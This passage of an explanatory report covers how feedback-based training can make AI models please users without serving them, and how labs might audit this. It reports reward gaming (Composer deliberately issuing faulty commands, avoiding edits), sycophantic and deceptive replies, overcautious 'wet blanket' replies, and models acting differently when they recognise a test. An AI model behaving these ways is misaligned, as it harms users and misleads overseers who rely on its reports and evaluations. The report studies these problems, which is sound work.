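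Filtering the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it classified as harmful before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned the behaviour from borderline ones the filter missed. Adding standard safety data, even as 75% of the total, also did little to reduce the harm. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was.

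No real person took part, and the researchers decided how exploitable users would respond. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic, because users who took a harmful action there always had a good experience. The experiment can't show how many real users would reward harmful advice, but it does show that a company can't rely on such users being rare.

### What Claude's users approved of

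A study of real conversations suggests that users sometimes approve of exchanges that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for chats with Anthropic's Claude that had what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. Examples include confirming a user's theory that relatives are spying on them, declaring a partner "toxic", and scripting a user's romantic messages word for word.

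Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations studied. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Ratings were different in the few cases with signs of actual harm. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average, while users who had acted against their values gave far fewer. Some of the latter had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Their low ratings partly reflect how the cases were selected, because the classifier often flagged a conversation because the user expressed regret. Still, the contrast makes sense, because users can give a thumbs down for a harm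 they have noticed, but somebody who now believes in a conspiracy has no reason to.

These ratings can't show that disempowerment caused the approval. They apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The topic of conversation probably doesn't explain the result, since the pattern held across topics.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness favored disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and applied best-of-N selection with the reward model. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore didn't favor them, as users' thumbs ratings seemed to, but it did little to discourage them either. The AI grader was noisy and sometimes changed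 its verdict because a reply added a phrase like "but you know best", so the test could have missed small effects.

### Arena votes and the Llama 4 dispute

Votes on Arena avoid some of these problems. Because voters compare answers to the same prompt, a vote can't simply reflect how much the person enjoyed the topic. But the votes produce a public ranking, and companies can design a model to win votes.

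In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled the model experimental, but many users assumed it matched the public release. They soon noticed that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators changed their policies and published more than 2,000 of the contests. AI News' *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reported that the public version later ranked well behind the leading models.

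*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 models on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that some companies could publish only their best result. Publishing only the best result inflates scores even without any change in style. If 27 equally good models each receive a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The paper also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from similar prompts. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this connection.

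Arena had already begun to separate style from substance in 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + \gamma z), \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Here s is the strength of each model and γ is how strongly length affects votes. (The full version also includes headings, bold text and lists, and rescales each difference.) Suppose answer A has 300 words and answer B has 100, so z = 0.5. If γ were 1.2, length alone would add 0.6 to A's advantage, and A would win 65% of votes if the two models were equally strong. The adjusted ranking uses only s.

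Length mattered much more than formatting. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In 2025, Arena added controls for emoji and tone, and Llama 4's experimental version and Grok-3 both dropped. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time.

These adjustments can remove credit for substance along with credit for style. The teacher's careful answer may be longer because it explains two dividend cuts, in which case controlling for length takes away some of the credit it deserves. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomised trials. The adjustments also don't address false answers that are short and neutral.

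### Needs that outsiders miss

Users' reactions contain information that no hired rater has. A rater might approve of a chart that seems complete, while the user might then ask for a label on the vertical axis. Arena found that the chatbot's very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some people had asked it to "roast" them. A rater following a politeness guideline could easily mark those replies down.

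Liu and colleagues measured how much a reward model can miss without the user's reaction. They took answers that had drawn complaints and had a stronger model write two replacements, one from the original prompt alone and one that also took the complaint into account. The reward model scored the second replacement higher 19% of the time when it wasn't given the complaint and 48% of the time when it was. Training on the improved answers led to gains on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

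The best evidence of successful use comes from programming. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

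$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when p is below 25%. The real reward was more complicated. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, an agent that carries out larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also became 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

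Composer also learned to exploit its reward. The engineers had been discarding examples in which it issued a faulty command, so it learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The engineers fixed the first problem by counting faulty commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

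Programming suits this method unusually well because programmers can run the code. An edit they keep has been tested to some extent, so keeping it is more like giving a hindsight rating than giving a heart. The teacher has no similar way to test advice about a dividend.

### Using reactions safely

Negative reactions are most useful as a warning of failure. OpenAI notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. A lab can group complaints and rephrased requests by subject and have qualified people investigate. Some complaints will be about a correct refusal or an unwelcome fact, and the lab can leave those out of training. A thumbs up deserves more suspicion, because users also give one when they haven't noticed a harm.

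If users' reactions enter the reward, their weight needs a cap. Suppose the main reward scores the teacher's careful answer 0.4 above the cheerful one, and a reward based on thumbs scores the cheerful one 1.2 above the careful one. If the second reward is added with weight w, the careful answer stays ahead only if 1.2w < 0.4, so w must be below one third. A cap gives no protection where the main reward scores both answers equally. Even at w = 0.1, the cheerful answer would then lead by 0.12, and under strong optimisation pressure (β = 0.1), a policy that initially gave both equally often would choose it 77% of the time.

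For this reason, the lab should first discard answers that fail an independent accuracy check, as in the canning example, and then rank the rest by users' reactions. Han and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the goodbyes, rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. Accuracy would be a better condition for the teacher's question, since annotators may also have found the cheerful answer helpful.

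The lab must also correct for who responds. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a user copies an answer only when two hidden conditions hold, that the user liked the answer and was inclined to act on it. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with each of two answers, a factual summary and a comforting chat. Half of the satisfied users copy the summary, but only 5% copy the chat. The copying rates are then 40% and 4%, although users liked the two equally. A reward model that counts every uncopied answer as a failure would misjudge 67% of the uncopied summaries and 79% of the uncopied chats.

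Their method estimates satisfaction and the inclination to copy together, and they prove that it removes the bias if its estimates of the hidden groups are correct. That condition is hard to meet, because a copying rate of 40% could mean that 80% of users were satisfied and half of them copied the answer, or that 50% were satisfied and 80% of them did. The researchers tested the method on existing ratings with simulated copying, so its accuracy with real users is unknown. They also assume that nobody copies an answer they dislike, though a user might copy a bad one to show a friend.

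A lab could check such estimates by asking a random sample of users, including those who pressed nothing, whether the answer helped, and offering a small payment so that most of them reply. If 80% of the sample were satisfied with the summaries and only 50% with the chats, the lab would know that the difference was real but that copying rates alone had exaggerated it. This would fix the sampling problem at modest cost, but the lab would still need to ask the same users again later about any advice whose results take time to appear.

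## Testing whether the trained model serves its users

Careful labelling doesn't guarantee a good model, because training can have effects nobody planned, such as the goodbyes Meta's chatbot learned from its reward for hearts. A lab therefore has to test both whether people like the finished model's answers more and whether those answers serve them better.

### An audit in five steps

1. Choose tasks whose outcomes someone can check later. Auditors might give the model a company's accounts up to last year, ask how safe the dividend is, and then look up what the company paid. The events should be too recent for the model's training data, or it may simply remember them.
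2. Record approval and outcome separately. Users say whether they accept an answer before they learn how it turned out. Somebody who knows neither their verdict nor which model wrote the answer then records the outcome.
3. Run the same tasks on the model before and after preference training, with the same instructions and tools. A comparison with another company's model would mix the effect of training with many other differences.
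4. Break the results down by type of user, and name the groups in advance.
5. Keep the test's raters and graders out of training. A model that has learned to please a particular grader will score well with it whether or not the answers have improved.

The last rule also applies to choosing between versions. If a lab trains 20 versions and releases whichever does best in the audit, it favours any version that happens to benefit from the audit's mistakes. The lab should set some cases aside for a final check.

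This kind of audit suits requests for facts, code, bookings and practical advice. It is little help in judging replies to the widower who asked whether an earlier ambulance would have saved his wife, because no later event shows which reply was better for him.

### Why teams see the gain and miss the loss

Suppose auditors collect 1,000 cases per model, with different cases for each. Approval rises after training, while good outcomes become slightly less common.

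| Measure | Before | After | Change in points | Cases per model needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 60% | 75% | +15 ± 4 | 150 |
| Good outcomes | 60% | 57% | −3 ± 4 | 4,200 |

The rise in approval is far larger than its margin of error, but the fall in good outcomes is smaller than its margin. The data are consistent with anything from a 7-point fall in good outcomes to a 1-point rise.

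The last column gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, if the true change is the one shown. The usual formula is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as fractions. The number 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For outcomes, this gives 7.84 × 0.485 / 0.0009, or about 4,200. Because the formula divides by the square of the change, a change one-fifth as large needs roughly 25 times as many cases.

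With 1,000 cases, the audit has only a 28% chance of detecting a real 3-point fall. Outcomes also cost more to collect than approval ratings, so a team may follow up only 200 cases per model, which cuts the chance to about 9%. The launch report then shows a large gain in approval and "no significant change" in outcomes, which readers can easily mistake for "no harm". But if the model gives a million pieces of advice, a 3-point fall means 30,000 more bad outcomes.

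A better launch rule would require evidence that outcomes have not become much worse. For example, a lab could release a model only if the data rule out a fall of more than 3 points. The model in the table would fail, because the data are consistent with a 7-point fall. If a model left outcomes unchanged at 60%, the audit would need about 4,200 cases for the model to have an 80% chance of passing. Under this rule, a lab could not launch a model just because its audit was too small to detect a fall.

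Testing both models on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If their outcomes differ in only 20% of cases, about 1,700 cases are enough to detect the 3-point fall. This works for code or factual questions, where auditors can check both answers, but not when a real person has to act on the advice, because the teacher can't both buy the shares and leave them alone.

Recording approval and outcome for the same case also helps. These invented figures are consistent with the totals above:

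| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, good outcome | 45% | 48% |
| Approved, bad outcome | 15% | 27% |
| Rejected, good outcome | 15% | 9% |
| Rejected, bad outcome | 25% | 16% |

The share of answers that users approved but that turned out badly rose by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5. Among approved answers, the share that turned out well fell from 75% before training to 64% afterwards. So 1,000 cases are enough to show that approval has become a worse guide to outcomes, but not whether outcomes have become worse overall.

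A small average change can also hide a large change in one group. Suppose one user in ten is in a vulnerable group whose good outcomes fall from 60% to 40%, while everyone else's fall by about one point. The overall fall is still 3 points. With 100 vulnerable users per model, the audit has an 82% chance of detecting the group's 20-point fall, which is higher than its chance of detecting the overall fall. But the auditors have to name the group in advance. If they test ten unaffected groups, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" change by luck.

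### What existing tests leave out

Few published tests follow this procedure in full. Most measure something easier, and they leave out different parts of it.

| Test | What it compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model benchmark | A reward model's ranking with annotators' choices | How a model trained on those scores behaves |
| Sycophancy test | Answers with and without the user's opinion | Whether the user believed the answer or acted on it |
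| UXBench | New replies, using a grader trained on users' likes and dislikes | Whether a likeable reply was correct or useful later |
| Vibe-testing | Two models' answers, on one user's tasks and criteria | Faults the user doesn't know to look for |
| Engagement study | AI preferences with votes on public websites | Whether the person who asked benefited |
| Randomised trial with follow-up | Later results for people who used different models | Rare harms, and harms that appear after the trial ends |

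### Testing the graders

According to Hong and colleagues, reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench and PPE mainly test whether a reward model ranks pairs of answers the way human annotators did. If the annotators chose the teacher's cheerful answer, a reward model earns a point for ranking it higher.

Even with perfect annotators, accuracy on such a benchmark can hide a serious fault. A reward model that ranks 900 of 1,000 pairs correctly might make 100 unrelated mistakes, or it might make all 100 by favouring agreement with the user. Both versions score 90%, but the policy can exploit the consistent mistake much more easily. The reward test with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt is better at finding this fault because it measures that bias directly.

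AI graders' judgments of what makes an answer good can also differ from the public's. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They sorted the answers to each question into four levels by number of votes, which removes much of the effect of a question's popularity. They had AI models write an answer for each level and scored all the answers on logic, emotional appeal and expression.

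The AI models put more explicit reasoning into their "popular" answers, with more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, votes were associated more with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and had a weak negative association with explicit logic. A predictor trained on the AI-written answers ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.947), but its rankings of real answers had a correlation of −0.073 with the votes. When four AI models judged real answers directly, the correlations between their judgments and the votes ranged from −0.127 to 0.182.

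Votes don't measure benefit either. The average answer had about 375, so nearly all must have come from people who hadn't asked the question. In a separate comparison, 100 annotators preferred unedited AI answers to matched real ones 60.4% of the time, although they usually thought the real answer looked more human. Votes, AI judgments and paid annotators' choices all measure some form of approval. Zhang and colleagues show that these measures can disagree substantially, but none of them shows which answer helped the person who asked.

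A model's score can depend heavily on the grader. In UXBench, a Gemini judge rated 93.3% of DeepSeek-R1's replies "good", while the grader that Hong and colleagues had trained on users' likes and dislikes rated only 39.5% "good". When comparing pairs of replies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored their own model families, giving them win rates of 75% to 84%, while Claude Opus 4.7 underrated its own. An audit that uses an AI grader should therefore choose one from a different family than the model being tested, and check its verdicts against people's.

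### Testing the replies

UXBench contains 7,400 cases from the logs of a Chinese assistant. Besides the task of predicting users' reactions, it has 4,900 prompts where users disliked the original reply and 500 conversations that end in a complaint. Models write new replies to these prompts and conversations, and the trained grader predicts whether a user would like them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the 4,900 prompts, with 57.1% good replies, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the complaints, with 12.8%.

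These percentages are better for ranking models than for estimating how many users would be satisfied. On the prediction task, the grader mistook 27.6% of bad replies for good ones. If it made mistakes at the same rate here, even a model whose replies were all bad would score about 27.6%. Yet GPT-5 mini scored 24.0% on the disliked prompts, and every model scored below 13% on the complaints. The grader must therefore make mistakes at a different rate on these cases, so its error rate on the prediction task can't be used to correct the scores.

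The test may also reward giving in to the user. Hong and colleagues found that good scores were associated with natural, direct openings such as "You are right. What I said earlier was inaccurate". That reply is fine when the complaint is justified, but it would be sycophantic if the teacher had wrongly insisted that the company had never cut its dividend, and a grader that predicts likes could still score it highly. UXBench is useful for finding replies that annoy people, but a lab should pair it with a check for accuracy.

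Sycophancy tests cover part of that gap, but labs should also check for the opposite fault, as Claude Sonnet 5 illustrates. In the model's June 2026 system card, which describes its tests and risks, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Users also run their own tests. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical people about "vibe-testing", which means trying a model on one's own tasks and judging it by one's own criteria. Of these people, 82% had done it, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The paper also examined 40 public comparisons of models and concluded that users personalise both what they ask and how they judge the reply.

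To automate this, they wrote four profiles of programmers, had an AI model rewrite standard coding problems to suit each one, and compared the resulting programs. If only one program passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise, AI judges compared the answers on qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's work, weighted for that profile. These are GPT-5.1's win rates against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model:

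| Profile | Original problem | Reworded without personal details | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| Researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original problems, GPT-5.1 often gave a short solution, while the smaller model gave something closer to a lesson, which the judges preferred for a beginner. GPT-5.1 did much better when the problem made clear who was asking. This suggests that choosing a model by its average score on generic prompts can give many users the wrong one.

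The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks from the numbers. AI judges and human annotators agreed 89% of the time on the original problems, but the human study included only eight personalised comparisons, and the results for those were inconclusive. The beginner was also an invented profile. Checking correctness before taste is still a good idea for an audit, and it resembles the earlier proposal to discard false answers before users vote. Without an independent check, the teacher could vibe-test two financial advisers thoroughly for clarity and tone and never learn that both had left out the dividend cuts.

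### Trials with real users

A randomised trial comes closest to the full audit. The lab randomly assigns people to the old or new model, records their first reactions, and later finds out what happened to them. A third group with no chatbot, which the British trial of personal advice lacked, would show whether either model helps.

Large companies already assign users at random in their A/B tests, but those tests usually don't measure outcomes for users. The checks that OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update passed didn't either. Adding an outcome measure needn't be very expensive. At the browser study's rate of $4.50 to $11.30 per pair of ratings, following 4,200 people for each of two models would cost roughly $38,000 to $95,000 in payments, plus the cost of the tracking system. If only 70% replied, the lab would have to recruit 6,000 people per model.

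Missing replies distort each group's measured success rate more than the difference between the groups, provided that people with the same outcome are equally likely to reply in both. Suppose 80% of people with a good outcome reply, but only 50% of those with a bad one. True success rates of 60% for the old model and 57% for the new one would then be measured as 70.6% and 68.0%. Both are far too high, but the measured fall of 2.6 points is close to the true fall of 3. The comparison would fail if the new model's pleasing style made disappointed users more willing to report a good outcome, so the lab should ask for facts or check records where it can.

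### What the latest system cards measure

The main AI companies now test more than whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes user wellbeing in its standard evaluations and reports mental health and child safety results comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. Earlier in the year, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse at responding to some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on its website. Testing can therefore catch a problem that matters to users before anyone measures outcomes for them.

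OpenAI's tests of health conversations have become much more detailed. In the October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, AI graders checked for replies that broke the company's rules on mental health or encouraged unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The main score was the share of replies that were "not unsafe". A model could score 100% by avoiding forbidden content even if its users became no less dependent on it.

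OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. The company worked with more than 80 licensed mental health experts on a new test that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. Expert criteria should be a better standard than a stranger's approval, but they still assess the reply rather than its effect on the person.

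OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October card for two of its models, reports results from this test, from HealthBench, and from conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies. It also has a section on factual errors in cases that users had flagged. These cases come from real use, but they miss the errors that users believed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate headings for health, hallucinations and deceiving users. It has none for sycophancy, though some of those tests may touch on it.

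All of these tests examine what a model writes. Simulated users can reveal how a conversation goes wrong, but they have no job, marriage or pension for auditors to check six months later. Testers' impressions don't show how users fare later either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer than earlier ones, which is useful to know but is a form of approval.

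Even user approval can differ from benchmark scores, as it did for OpenAI's November models. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) describes early testers who complained of unproductive loops, confusing replies and tasks abandoned too soon, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believes some of them missed last-minute improvements. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. These views come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how common the problems are, but they are a good reason to check AI-graded results with a random sample of users.

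A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's simulated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator examined the model's internal workings, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this happened in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. If the change made replies more careful, the tests would overstate how well the model treats ordinary users. Trials in everyday use should be less affected, because the model could not tell from the teacher's question that someone plans to ask in the spring whether the dividend was paid.
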